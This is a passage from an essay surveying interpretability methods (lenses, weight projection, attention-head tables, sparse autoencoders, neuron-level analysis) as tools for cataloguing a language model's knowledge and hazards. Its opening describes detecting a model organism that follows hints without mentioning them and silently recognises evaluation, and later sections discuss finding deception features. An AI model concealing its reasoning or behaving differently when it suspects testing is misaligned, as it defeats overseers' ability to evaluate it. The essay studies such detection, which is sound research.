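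The lens's errors are easier to count when it is used as a detector. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) tests whether the J-lens can predict the behaviour of a model built to study how models recognise that they are being tested without saying so. The researchers choose sets of words, including one set from Gurnee and colleagues, and check whether the probability the lens gives those words separates cases with the behaviour from cases without it. They measure this with AUC, the probability that a random case with the behaviour scores higher than a random case without it, so guessing gives 0.5. This method requires knowing which words to look for, and nobody has the right list for an inventory of unknown knowledge.

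An informal test on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model used the same measure. The model had learned to follow hints without mentioning them, and a detector based on the J-lens reached an AUC of 0.746. A program that only counted words in the transcript reached 0.690, and the gap was smaller than the margin the tester had set in advance. On control inputs with no hidden behaviour, the J-lens detector scored 0.591. The tester treated this as chance, but the reported interval of 0.532 to 0.659 lies above 0.5, so the detector may have picked up a slight pattern unrelated to the hints.

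These results suggest using a lens to form hypotheses and then checking them in another way. An unexpected word on the list can give an investigator a good question to ask the model, but the investigator shouldn't add it to an inventory of what the model knows without checking it first.

### Different words from the same activation

The texts used to fit a lens also affect which tokens it lists. He et al. fitted one J-lens on English texts and another on Chinese texts, then applied both to the same activations. On Ministral-3-8B, an open model from Mistral, the two lenses had different top tokens for 64–100% of prompts, depending on the layer. Two lenses fitted on different texts in the same language differed for only 1–10%. For a Chinese prompt about the capital of the United Kingdom, the English lens for Qwen3.5-9B listed "London" and the Chinese lens listed "伦敦", the Chinese name for London.

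Gurnee and colleagues found English words in the J-lens while Sonnet 4.5 worked on a Chinese prompt, and took this as a sign that the model partly thinks in English. Another group, He and colleagues, objects that the language of the top tokens can't establish this on its own. But Gurnee and colleagues also found that swapping the English directions for "big" and "long" changed the model's Chinese answer from the word for "big" to the word for "long".

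To see whether two different words have the same source, He and colleagues developed Sparse Readout Prism, or SRP. It works on the unembedding matrix, which has one row for each token. A sparse autoencoder rewrites every row as a combination of shared features:

row for a token = average row + z₁ × d₁ + z₂ × d₂ + … + remainder

Each d is the direction of a feature, and each z says how much of it the token's row contains. A lens scores a token by multiplying its row by the vector that the lens has prepared, x, so the score splits up in the same way:

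contribution of feature i = zᵢ × (dᵢ · x)

For the prompt "The programmer reproduced the crash and filed a", the logit lens on a small Qwen model scores "bug" 20.37 points above "insect". The contributions of SRP's features add up to 20.43 points, leaving a remainder of −0.06, and the largest come from features related to software defects. The lens alone would list "bug" without showing which meaning was involved. In a test on 20 ambiguous words, the eight most informative features for each sense identified the right meaning 90% of the time, compared with 96% for a classifier that used the whole vector.

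For London, SRP found that the same feature contributed most to both the English and the Chinese word. When the two lenses disagreed, their words shared a top feature in 44% of cases on Qwen and about 60% on Ministral. An inventory could use such matches to merge entries that differ only in language. In the remaining cases the top features also differed, so translation probably doesn't explain every disagreement.

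SRP's explanations are also approximate. Across six models, SRP reproduced 72–81% of the score differences tested with the right sign and an error below half. Retraining it can divide the same score among different features. Since it only explains scores that a lens has already produced, it can't recover information the lens missed.

### One input at a time

Someone using a lens doesn't have to guess the answer but still has to choose the text the model reads. The J-space seems to hold only about 25 token directions at a time, so a single reading can show very little of what the model knows.

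Covering a domain would take many inputs. For an open model, a crawl could supply subject names, and researchers could read the activations at the end of each name. With 6.1 million subjects, as in the crawl of GPT-4.1, the top ten tokens at 25 layers would come to about 1.5 billion entries. Another program would have to sort them, and names that the crawl never reached would still be missing.

Names alone might not be enough either, since the line-width experiment shows that different questions can bring out different information from the same text. A researcher would need to vary the questions as well as the subjects, which brings back much of the difficulty of sampling. Projecting the weights onto the vocabulary avoids having to choose inputs, but it loses the context that makes many lens readings understandable.

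## Reading the weights without any prompt

The weights stay the same whatever the input, so researchers can list what they contain without first choosing a question or a text. Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, give this as a reason for studying the weights, because findings from one set of inputs may not hold for others. Reading the weights also takes little compute, since it doesn't require running the model.

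The numbers in the weights are hard to interpret. Most methods use vocabulary projection. They multiply a vector from the weights by the unembedding matrix, as the logit lens does with an activation, and list the tokens with the highest scores.

### Keys and values

The MLP layers, also known as feed-forward layers, hold about two thirds of a typical model's parameters. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed reading each one as a memory made of many pairs of vectors. The first vector in a pair, the key, measures how well the incoming text matches some pattern. The second, the value, is what the layer adds to the residual stream when it does:

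MLP output = m₁ × v₁ + m₂ × v₂ + m₃ × v₃ + …

mᵢ = f(x · kᵢ)

Here x is the incoming vector, kᵢ and vᵢ are the key and value of pair i, and f is a simple function that, in the model they studied, turns negative matches into zero. A layer usually has four times as many pairs as x has numbers, according to *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). The 16-layer model in the 2020 study had 65,536 pairs.

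To find out what the keys respond to, the researchers searched the training text for the passages that best matched each of 160 keys. Graduate students found at least one pattern in every key's passages. One key responded to passages about television shows, another to passages ending in "substitutes". This method can't be used with the weights alone, because it also requires the training text, which outsiders often can't get.

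Values can be read without any text by projecting them onto the vocabulary. One value in layer 15 has "each" as its top word, and 68% of the 50 passages that best matched its key continued with "each", as in "when bees and wasps resemble each". Such close agreement is rare. The value's top word matched the next word of the best-matching passage for at most about 3.5% of key-value pairs in the upper layers, and for almost none in the first ten. The rate expected by chance is 0.0004%, so the projections contain real information, but mostly not a prediction of the next word.

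### What the value vectors list

Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, suggest that a value promotes a whole group of related words. The projection gives every token w a score:

score of w = e_w · vᵢ

where e_w is the token's row in the unembedding matrix. When the layer adds mᵢ × vᵢ to the residual stream, it multiplies the probability of w by exp(mᵢ × score), before the model rescales the probabilities to add up to one. With a score of 2 and an mᵢ of 0.5, the factor is about 2.7. Only mᵢ depends on the input, so anyone with the weights can read off the ranking of the tokens.

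For example, one value in layer 17 of a 24-layer GPT-2 has the top tokens "peaceful", "stable", "healthy", "calm" and "trustworthy". Another, in layer 15, has "safe", "safer", "safety" and "apologize" along with "neither", "course", "Compact" and "cart". The researchers picked both by hand because they looked coherent, so most lists are probably messier.

They also drew ten value vectors at random from each layer of two models and had graduate students look for themes shared by at least four of each vector's top 30 tokens. In the smallest GPT-2, 37% of the listed tokens belonged to a theme, compared with 16% for random vectors. In the 16-layer model from the 2020 study, the figures were 55.1% and 22.7%. The researchers think these results understate how much meaning the vectors hold, since people find it hard to judge words without context. Each vector took 8.5 minutes on average, so judging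 all 36,864 in the smallest GPT-2 would take about 5,200 hours.

The projected words reflect what the vectors do. When the researchers permanently switched on ten vectors whose projected words sounded harmless, the share of toxic replies to provocative prompts fell from 58.5% to 30.8%.

Still, these lists of related words do not state facts. In GPT-2, the number mᵢ can be negative, in which case the same vector suppresses the words at the top of its list and promotes those at the bottom. Some values also combine several concepts. One that the students annotated lists words for positions and directions, such as "front" and "upstream", mixed with "name" and "surname".

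A layer also adds together hundreds of value vectors for a typical input. In at least 68% of the cases in the 2020 study, the layer's top word was not the top word of any single value vector. A fact that appears only when vectors are combined will not be on any single vector's list, and there are too many possible combinations to check.

### Attention heads as tables

Each attention layer contains several heads that work in parallel. A head has one matrix that determines which earlier tokens it attends to and another, W, that determines what it passes on from them. Elhage and colleagues showed how to turn W into a table of token pairs in very small models, and Dar and colleagues extended this to full-size ones:

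M = E × W × U

E is the embedding matrix and U is the unembedding matrix. The cell in row "France" and column "Paris" measures how strongly the head promotes "Paris" when it attends to "France".

The medium-sized GPT-2 has 384 heads, so its tables have nearly a trillion cells in total. Dar and colleagues looked at the top 50 pairs for a few hand-picked heads. Some heads linked words by geography or gender, and others joined parts of words. This shows that readable heads exist but not how common they are.

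Two of their other experiments are closer to what an auditor would want. In one, they averaged the embeddings of "cm", "kg" and "inches" and ranked the MLP vectors by similarity to the average, which turned up vectors about measurement. An auditor could search for a hazardous subject the same way if they already had words for it. In the other, they fine-tuned GPT-2 to classify film reviews and projected the changes in its weights. Words such as "masterpiece" and "incompetence" came up often, so the projection had picked up what the model was newly trained on. Oddly, these words appeared in the changes to the MLP keys and most of the attention matrices but not in the changes to the MLP values, so an auditor who read only the values would have missed them.

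Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, made the reading of heads systematic. For a relation such as country to capital, they collect pairs of single tokens and calculate

relation score = pairs whose second token is among the top k in the first token's row / all pairs

with k usually 10 or 25, depending on the model. If the score reaches 15%, they count the head as implementing the relation. That is a low bar, which they set by comparison with randomly initialised heads.

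They scored every attention head in six models on 20 relations, then checked the scores against what the heads did on short texts. For Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation between the two was 0.85 for capitals but only 0.49 for matching products with companies.

They also removed the highest-scoring heads, up to 150 in most models, and measured how well the model could still do the task. The table shows accuracy for five relations in Pythia 12B.

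| Relation | All heads in place | Relation's heads removed | Random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 97% | 0% | 95% |
| Country to language | 100% | 8% | 96% |
| Word to first letter | 91% | 34% | 87% |
| Object to category | 78% | 39% | 68% |
| Copying a word | 100% | 68% | 100% |

Removing the heads for capitals left accuracy on other tasks unchanged, at about 90%. In the Llama models, removing a relation's heads often reduced accuracy on that relation by less, but for 9 of 11 relations the drop was still larger than both the drop on other tasks and the drop from removing random heads. This is much better causal evidence than most readings of weights have, although it is about whole relations, not individual facts.

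To use this score, a tester has to name the relation first. To avoid that, Elhelo and Geva took the 30 tokens that each head amplifies most, listed the top five tokens in each one's row, and asked GPT-4o to describe any pattern. GPT-4o found a pattern for 62% of the heads in GPT-2 XL and Pythia 6.9B. The share was 60–96% in the middle and upper layers but 20–60% in the early and last ones. In 80% of cases, human judges agreed with GPT-4o about whether there was a pattern.

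The 62% is the share of heads that have a label, not the share of the model's knowledge that the labels cover. Many of the labels describe spelling or grammar. Among 107 labelled heads, 36% performed operations such as capitalising words, and 26% performed operations such as completing them, as in "inhib" to "inhibition". The other 38% were semantic. Elhelo and Geva report one of these as a new finding: it maps a period of time to a longer one, as in "day" to "month" and "month" to "year". Patterns like this add little to a list of facts.

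Multi-token names cause a more basic problem. Scores based on single-token names predicted how heads handle multi-token names about as well as single-token ones in 53 of 64 comparisons, so the method can find the heads that deal with capitals in general. But it can't list the facts about a particular multi-token name. The table has one row for "Jordan", which the basketball player shares with the country and the river, and no row for "Michael Jordan". The model builds a vector for the full name only when it processes that name. Most people, chemicals and organisms have multi-token names, so such a table leaves out most of the subjects an inventory would need.

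### Paths through the whole model

A value vector or a head is only one component. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Computation with Jets*, try to separate complete paths from the input token to the output scores. This would be easy if every layer simply multiplied its input by a matrix. With two layers, A and then B, the residual stream would give

(I + B)(I + A) = I + A + B + BA

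The four terms are four paths: one that skips both layers, one through A, one through B, and one through both. A model with L layers would have 2^L paths.

Real layers are not linear, so the terms don't separate exactly. Chen and colleagues use jets, which are Taylor expansions cut off at a chosen order. They expand each layer around each separate contribution to its input and put whatever the expansion misses into a remainder.

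The output of a path that avoids attention depends only on the current token. Researchers can therefore feed the path every token in the vocabulary, one at a time, and record the score of every possible next token. This produces a complete table of two-token sequences, or bigrams, without running any text through the model. Paths through one attention layer give three-token sequences, but a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would make 125 trillion of them.

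These tables can show what further training has changed. For example, "**kwargs", a common Python expression, was among the top 1,000 bigrams for a version of Llama 2 trained on Python code. Most of the published examples, though, are just single words split in two, such as "like" and "wise".

Chen and colleagues also used the bigrams to measure toxicity without a set of test prompts. They took pairs of tokens from a list of toxic words and added up the probability that the second token follows the first:

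toxic mass = sum of P(second token | first token) over the listed pairs

They compared Llama-2-7B with its chat version, which developers had trained on human feedback to behave better. On ToxiGen, a standard benchmark, the toxicity score fell from 21.25 to 0. The toxic mass fell only from 0.03445 to 0.03377, or about 2%. They conclude that the training hid toxic knowledge instead of erasing it. Results from provocative prompts support this conclusion. On the hardest ones, the chat model's toxicity was 84%, compared with 88% for the original.

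The prompts are the stronger evidence. Interpreting a 2% fall in the index requires knowing how far it falls when a model has really lost the knowledge. The bigram paths also leave out attention, and Chen and colleagues accept that the remainder can be large. The method needs no prompts, but it does need a word list, so it measures only hazards that somebody has already described. A dangerous procedure is also much less likely than an insult to show up in pairs of adjacent tokens.

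### Whether facts sit in particular neurons

If each fact had its own small place in the weights, someone could in principle list what the model knows by going through those places one at a time. In 2021 Damai Dai and colleagues argued that models store facts roughly this way. They claimed to trace a fact such as Canada's capital to between two and five MLP neurons, where a neuron is one key-value pair. Their method raises a neuron's activation from zero to its normal level and adds up the effect on the probability of the right answer. Silencing the neurons they found made the right answer less likely and left other tokens largely unaffected.

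In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues proposed a more complicated account, in which MLP layers in the middle of the model retrieve the fact and attention copies it to the output. They also developed ROME, which edits facts by changing the MLP weights. The following year, Peter Hase and colleagues found that the results of ROME's edits did not always match where Meng's tracing method had located the facts, so a successful edit may not show where a fact was stored.

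In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) deny that these neurons store knowledge at all. They applied Dai's method to grammar and found one neuron in BERT linked to "this" and "that" and another linked to "these" and "those". Silencing neurons mostly shifted the model's probabilities without changing its answer.

Edits with ROME also failed to carry over to closely related statements. If an edit makes a model output that Canada's capital is Rome, for instance, the model should also output that Rome is the capital of Canada. An edit about what dentists do to toothache should also apply to "tooth pain". Niu and colleagues conclude that MLP layers store "token expression patterns", which link words but do not constitute knowledge.

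Their results are good evidence against treating a neuron as an entry in a database, but the conclusion depends on a demanding definition of knowledge. The grammar experiment shows that Dai's method finds neurons for any regular link between words, but some of those links may still be facts. The test with reversed statements is also rather strict. Calderon and colleagues found that models often fail to recall encoded facts in reverse, so an edit that works in only one direction may still have changed a stored fact.

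Later work suggests that the weights involved are spread out. Elhelo and Geva found that many heads implement the same relation to varying degrees. Chen and colleagues found two separate MLP layers in Llama 2 that help add "-ing" to a word. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* reports that a fact depends on different parameters for different tasks, so a neuron found with one type of question may not matter for another. Reading the weights one vector at a time would therefore probably reveal only fragments of some facts.

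### Labelling features by what they promote

Vocabulary projection can be more useful for labelling a component than for listing facts. Researchers usually label a neuron or dictionary feature by collecting the texts that activate it most and having a language model describe what they have in common. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) instead project the feature onto the vocabulary and ask GPT-4o mini to describe it from the 50 highest- and 50 lowest-scoring tokens. They call this output-centric because the label describes how the feature affects the model's output.

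The two kinds of label can differ because one describes the text that activates a feature and the other describes the tokens the feature promotes. One feature was active mainly on text about business and competition, but the tokens it promoted concerned war. Both labels are needed to see that it helps to produce phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". Among 100 features whose labels had passed the researchers' tests, the two labels were similar for 41. For 23 they described different aspects that made sense together, for another 23 the projection gave a broader concept, and for 13 there was no clear connection.

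The researchers tested labels in two ways. First, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature according to its label and five that shouldn't, and the label passed if the first five activated the feature more on average. Second, they amplified the feature while the model wrote, and a judge given only the label had to pick the resulting texts out of three sets. Labels from activating text did better on the first test and labels from projections on the second, often by a wide margin. Combining them generally worked best, and for Gemma 2 it improved on the best single method by 6–10% on both tests.

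Projections can also find features that the usual method misses. In some dictionaries for Gemma 2, up to 29% of features seemed to be "dead", meaning that no text in the dataset activated them. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 such features and generated prompts from their projected tokens and labels. These prompts activated 62% of the features from the residual stream and 9.1% of those from MLP layers. For most of the activated features, a single token after the start-of-text marker was enough. The usual method had missed these features because the dataset didn't contain the right text, a problem that reading the weights is meant to avoid.

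The labels are still limited to what the model's tokens can express, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues expect them to work poorly for features that track things like position in a text. The method also still depends partly on the choice of inputs. A neuron's vector comes straight from the model's weights, but a dictionary feature comes from a sparse autoencoder trained on the model's activations, so the texts that produced those activations influence which features there are to label.

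## Dictionary features as a catalogue of concepts

Many neurons in a model seem to respond to several concepts each, so a list of its neurons probably can't serve as a list of its concepts. In a well-known example from an image model, one neuron responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars.

The usual explanation is superposition, described earlier as the packing of many nearly perpendicular directions into one space. Each neuron is one axis in the space of activations. If 10,000 concept directions share a space with 1,000 axes, most of those directions must have components along many axes, so each neuron helps represent many concepts.

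In the smallest example from Elhage and colleagues, a network must store five features in two numbers. If the features are active most of the time, the network keeps the two most important and drops the others. If they are rarely active, it can keep more of them. Suppose it spaces all five evenly around a circle, 72 degrees apart. Activating one feature with a strength of 1 then also gives a false reading of 0.31 (the cosine of 72 degrees) on each of its neighbours. The network can remove these false readings by subtracting about 0.31 from every reading and setting negative results to zero. An error remains when both neighbours of a feature are active together, because their false readings add up to 0.62.

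That seldom happens if features are rare, and language models have many rare features. Elhage and colleagues note that models know about several of the paper's authors, who presumably appear in far fewer than one in a million tokens.

### How a sparse autoencoder separates features

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to separate a model's activations into features, without specifying beforehand which concepts to look for. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three of them on Claude 3 Sonnet, a mid-sized Anthropic model from March 2024.

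The first half of the autoencoder, the encoder, calculates how active each feature is:

fᵢ = max(0, eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

Here x is the model's activation, eᵢ is the direction that the encoder uses to detect feature i, and bᵢ is a learned offset. The second half, the decoder, tries to rebuild the activation by adding up the features' own directions, d₁, d₂ and so on, plus a constant vector c:

x̂ = c + f₁ × d₁ + f₂ × d₂ + …

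Training adjusts all these numbers to make the following loss as small as possible, on average, over many activations:

loss = |x − x̂|² + λ × (f₁ × |d₁| + f₂ × |d₂| + …)

The first part is the error in the rebuilt activation. The second part penalizes every active feature in proportion to its strength, which pushes the autoencoder to rebuild each activation from a few features. The number λ sets the weight of this penalty. The penalty includes the lengths |dᵢ| because otherwise the autoencoder could reduce it by halving every fᵢ and doubling every dᵢ, without changing the rebuilt activation.

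The three dictionaries for Sonnet had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, and all took their input from the residual stream halfway through the model. On average, fewer than 300 features were active at a given token.

### How features get their labels

After training, a feature is only a numbered direction. Researchers label it from the texts that activate it most or from the tokens it promotes, as described earlier.

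The first guess at a feature's label often needs correcting. One of Sonnet's features was active on the misspelled variable name "rihgt" in a Python program and on similar mistakes in two other programming languages, but not on spelling mistakes in English prose, so "typo" would have been the wrong label. The feature also responded to division by zero and to invalid inputs, so the researchers settled on "code error". When they amplified it while Sonnet processed a correct program, Sonnet produced a false error message.

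Templeton and colleagues checked four labels more formally by having Claude 3 Opus rate about 1,000 activations of each feature. Texts that activated a feature strongly fitted its label well, and those that activated it weakly fitted less well. The Golden Gate Bridge feature, for example, was weakly active for other San Francisco landmarks.

The reverse check, whether a feature is active whenever the text fits its label, proved much harder, and the researchers left it for later work. This check matters at least as much as the first for a catalogue. If a feature labelled "toxins" responds to only a third of toxins, the catalogue will look more complete than it is.

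### The plan to list every feature and check it

In their 2022 work on superposition, Elhage and colleagues explain why a complete list of a model's features would matter for safety. Tests on chosen inputs can show that a model misbehaves, but not that it never will. With that list, researchers could make claims about the whole model, and they might notice hazards that nobody had thought to test for. Elhage and colleagues considered this the most promising way to catch such "unknown unknowns".

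They hoped to show, for example, that no feature related to deception takes part in certain circuits, the chains of components that produce the model's behaviour. They did not mean that a model is safe if the list contains no feature for deception, since a model that represents the world well will also represent the unpleasant things in it. The plan therefore requires a complete list, correct labels and an account of how the model uses each feature.

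### Which concepts had a feature

Templeton and colleagues tested how complete their dictionaries were. They gave Sonnet a short phrase, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and took the five most active features at the phrase's last token. Sonnet labelled each feature based on the texts that activate it, and a person judged whether any label singled out the concept. A label about mid-20th-century physicists, "especially" Feynman, was just specific enough to count, while one with "such as" Feynman was not.

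Sonnet could list all the London boroughs when asked and could name dozens of streets in many of them. But the researchers found features for only about 60% of the boroughs, even in the largest dictionary.

They then looked at chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, with 100–200 concepts in each category, and counted how often each name appeared in text like that used for training. Common concepts nearly always had a feature and rare ones mostly did not. The frequency at which a concept had an even chance of a feature was similar across the four categories, and it depended on how many of the dictionary's features were alive. (A "dead" feature is one that was never active in a sample of 10 million tokens.)

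| Features in the dictionary | Dead | Alive | Even chance of a feature for concepts slightly rarer than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 million | 2% | 1.0 million | once in 1.0 million tokens |
| 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million | once in 2.7 million tokens |
| 33.6 million | 65% | 12 million | once in 12 million tokens |

By this rule, covering a concept that appears once in a billion tokens takes a dictionary with roughly a billion living features, 83 times as many as the largest one had. If the amount of training data has to grow at the same rate, as Templeton and colleagues suggest, the compute required would rise about 7,000-fold, because it is proportional to the number of features times the length of training. Hazardous technical details tend to be rare in ordinary text, so they would be among the last things such a dictionary covered.

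The test is limited as a measure of what Sonnet knows. The autoencoders were trained on text very similar to Sonnet's training data, so the results can't show whether a concept's frequency in the autoencoders' data or in Sonnet's determines if it gets a feature. If the autoencoders' data matters, researchers could fill gaps by training them on more text about a chosen subject, but they would have to think of the subject first.

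A missing feature also doesn't mean that the model lacks the information. Templeton and colleagues give the example of a dictionary that has no feature for New York City but has one for large cities that are not capitals and another for places in New York state. Together, these two features identify the city, but someone reading the catalogue one entry at a time would not find it.

### How many features a layer can store

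A catalogue would be easier to judge if researchers knew how long it ought to be. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, calculate how wide a layer must be to hold m features when at most k of them are active at once. They require that a single direction be enough to read each feature to within a fixed error. Leaving out constants, the width d has these bounds:

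sufficient width: k² × log m

necessary width: (k² / log k) × log(m / k)

The number of features can therefore grow exponentially with the width. Doubling the width can roughly square the number of features, while doubling the number of features active at once requires about four times the width.

The proof of the first bound uses random directions whose coordinates are each 1/√d or −1/√d. The chance that two of them overlap by more than μ is at most 2 × e^(−dμ²/2). In a layer 10,000 numbers wide, every pair among 12 million random directions would almost certainly overlap by less than 0.1.

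Interference between active features is a tighter limit than space. With 300 features active at full strength, overlaps of up to 0.1 could add up to an error 30 times as large as the signal. But typical overlaps would be about 0.01, and positive and negative ones would mostly cancel out, leaving an error of about 0.17 times the signal. The bounds apply to the worst combination of features, so a model that only has to handle typical combinations could store more features than the bounds allow.

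This means a layer's width gives the list-and-check plan no useful ceiling on the number of entries. The paper also finds that the necessary width grows only in proportion to k, instead of k², if the model can use a more complicated calculation to read its features. If a model packs its features that tightly, a sparse autoencoder would not be able to find them, because its encoder reads each one with a single direction. Garg and colleagues show that adding an offset and an activation function, as the encoder does, makes little difference.

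### Gaps and false entries

The most obvious gap is the part of the activation that the autoencoder fails to rebuild. In Sonnet, the dictionaries left up to 35% of the variance unexplained. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that when the rebuilt activations replace the real ones at one layer of the residual stream, the model predicts text about as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. Neel Nanda, another interpretability researcher, agreed with the general point but replied that the conversion into compute is hard to get right. The estimate is also two years old, and autoencoders have improved since.

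Larger dictionaries divide concepts more finely. The 1-million-feature dictionary had one feature for San Francisco, the next larger one had two, and the largest had eleven. Splitting inflates the number of entries, but a reader can still recognise the split entries as related.

A worse problem is that a narrow feature can replace a broader one on some of the texts where both apply. Suppose that a text about sarin calls for two features, "toxic chemicals" and "sarin", each with a strength of 1 and at right angles to the other. Using both adds 2λ to the loss. If the autoencoder instead learns a single "sarin" direction that includes the toxic part, this adds only 1.41λ, because the combined vector has a length of √2. The feature for toxic chemicals is then inactive on sarin, but its label doesn't mention the exception. David Chanin and colleagues described this in 2024 as feature absorption.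 In one of their examples, a feature for words beginning with S was not active on the word "short". An auditor who monitored only the general feature could miss the chemicals that were important enough to have their own features.

The list also depends on chance. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose reported in 2025 that two dictionaries of about 131,000 features, trained on the same activations from Llama 3 8B but with different random starting values, shared only about 30% of their features. The capture-recapture formula used to estimate fish populations would put the total at around 440,000, but it assumes the features exist in the model independently of the dictionary. The two dictionaries may instead divide the same information in different ways, in which case there is no total to estimate.

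A feature may make sense to a reader without reflecting anything the model has learned. In 2025 Thomas Heap and colleagues trained autoencoders on language models with random weights. By automated scoring, the resulting features were about as easy to interpret as those from trained models. This is possible because the text itself has structure. A random network still gives the word "bridge" its own vector, and an autoencoder can find it. A good label is therefore weak evidence of knowledge unless researchers also show that the feature affects what the model does, as Templeton and colleagues did for some of their features.

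### A catalogue of unsafe topics

In *Safe-SAIL*, Weng, Zheng and colleagues (2025) tried to build a catalogue of safety-related concepts only. They trained autoencoders on five layers of Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model from Alibaba, using prompts and responses about pornography, politics, violence and terrorism. They published a database of 1,758 labelled features, 309 of which relate to pornography.

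The search for relevant features used 10,000 pairs of prompts. Each pair contained a prompt on an unsafe topic and a language model's rewrite of it, which removed the topic and changed as little else as possible. A feature was a candidate if it was active on many of the original prompts and few of the rewrites. A language model then labelled the candidates.

The number of features they found depended heavily on how many the autoencoder could use at once. The table shows their results for the MLP output of one layer, with 20,480 features in each dictionary. The middle column shows how much the model's prediction loss rose when the autoencoder's reconstruction replaced the real output.

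| Features active per token | Rise in prediction loss | Safety features found |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.124 | 366 |
| 200 | 0.069 | 1,160 |
| 500 | 0.048 | 775 |
| 1,000 | 0.020 | 264 |
| 2,000 | 0.002 | 0 |

The most accurate dictionary contained no safety features, even though the model was the same throughout. It had 2,000 features active at every token, so most of them probably responded to both prompts in a pair and none stood out. An auditor who used only that dictionary might have concluded that the model had no concept of violence. The setting that gave the most safety features rebuilt the output less accurately than three of the others, so researchers can't choose a dictionary by its accuracy alone.

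Many of the labels are also rough. Weng and colleagues tested each one by having a language model predict from the label where the feature would be active, and correlated the predictions with the real activations. When DeepSeek-R1 wrote the labels, the average correlation was 0.33, and 80% of labels scored above 0.2, their threshold for calling a feature interpretable. Only 43% of the labels written by a smaller model, QwQ-32B, passed that threshold. A correlation of 0.33 accounts for only about 11% of the variation in a feature's activity.

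In one experiment, the researchers asked the model about the main function of 20 adult websites. Three features generally tracked how confidently it identified a site as pornographic. The exception was OnlyFans, which the model classified confidently even though the features were hardly active. Either other features were responsible or the model only loosely linked the site with adult content.

This makes another of their conclusions less certain. Qwen refused a request related to child sexual abuse in English but not in Hindi, where the features for concepts such as sexual exploitation were weak or absent. Weng and colleagues infer that the model didn't understand these concepts in Hindi. That may be right, but the OnlyFans result shows that a model can recognise something even when the expected features don't activate.

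The database also covers only topics the researchers chose in advance. They name privacy leaks, self-replication and deception among the concerns they have yet to add, and each would need its own set of prompts.

### Whether knowledge divides into features

The list-and-check plan assumes that a complete list exists. Critics call this the strong feature hypothesis, which says that everything a model represents is a direction with one meaning that a person can understand, so a long enough list would describe the whole model. Good evidence supports the weaker claim that many concepts have directions, but the weaker claim doesn't imply the strong one.

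One difficulty is that an autoencoder may learn features for combinations of concepts instead of the concepts themselves, so a longer catalogue is not necessarily a better one. Suppose a model represents coloured shapes with three features for colours and three for shapes. A large autoencoder might learn nine features, one for each combination, because it then needs only one feature instead of two to represent a red circle. The list would be longer but would describe the model less well. In the extreme case, an autoencoder could learn a separate feature for every text in its training data.

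Some of a model's knowledge may not correspond to any feature. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that a system can behave as if it follows a rule without containing an explicit statement of it. A chess program might move its knights correctly as a result of many small calculations, none of which represents the rule for knights. If Sonnet's knowledge of some London boroughs is like this, even a much larger dictionary won't have features for them. Some features might also exist but be impossible to label from text, such as one that counts the steps in an internal calculation.

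These objections seriously weaken the case for using dictionaries to rule hazards out, but they do much less to weaken the case for using them to find things. Kenny Peng, who worked on the capacity bounds, and colleagues argued in 2025 that sparse autoencoders are a poor choice for detecting or changing concepts researchers already know about, but a good one for discovering concepts they don't. A probe trained on labelled examples often detects a known concept better, but someone has to name the concept and supply the examples. An autoencoder's list can include concepts nobody thought to look for, which a fixed set of questions can't provide. Even an incomplete list is valuable for this purpose, provided that someone checks each unexpected concept in another way.

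*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* argues that the larger aim of full understanding is worth pursuing because researchers can measure progress towards it. One proposed test replaces a feature's real activations with activations predicted from its explanation, and checks whether the model still performs as well. Safe-SAIL's labels would probably do badly on this test, but the test would show whether later labels were better.

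Other researchers now doubt that reading a model requires a dictionary. Cammarata's working hypothesis in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* is that the field misread its early evidence for superposition. In preliminary checks of the open model Qwen3-32B, he counted a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and estimated that about 90% had one main job. A project he started at OpenAI in 2023 had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable in an older model. He accepts that the 90% figure depends on what counts as one job and how many weak activations are ignored.

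*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) provides more systematic evidence from another Qwen model. Removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%, so its predictions seem to depend mostly on strong activations. A language model given written descriptions of the neurons could tell with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would be active in a passage. However, the comparison passages were random, which makes the task easier than telling apart two passages on similar subjects.

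A catalogue of neurons would avoid several problems with dictionaries, because the number of neurons is fixed, they don't change with a random seed, and there is no rebuilding error. It would still not be a list of facts. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. But one neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds the word "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. An entry labelled "John" would be correct but would reveal neither fact. Making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, although most of these represented related concepts.

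Two of the leading research groups have moved away from trying to explain models completely. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had shifted from reverse-engineering models to working on specific safety problems. Anthropic's team, which had pursued the dictionary approach furthest, had long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them down into interpretable components. It followed DeepMind's team a year later and, according to Lindsey (2026) in *Interpretability team priorities update*, now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

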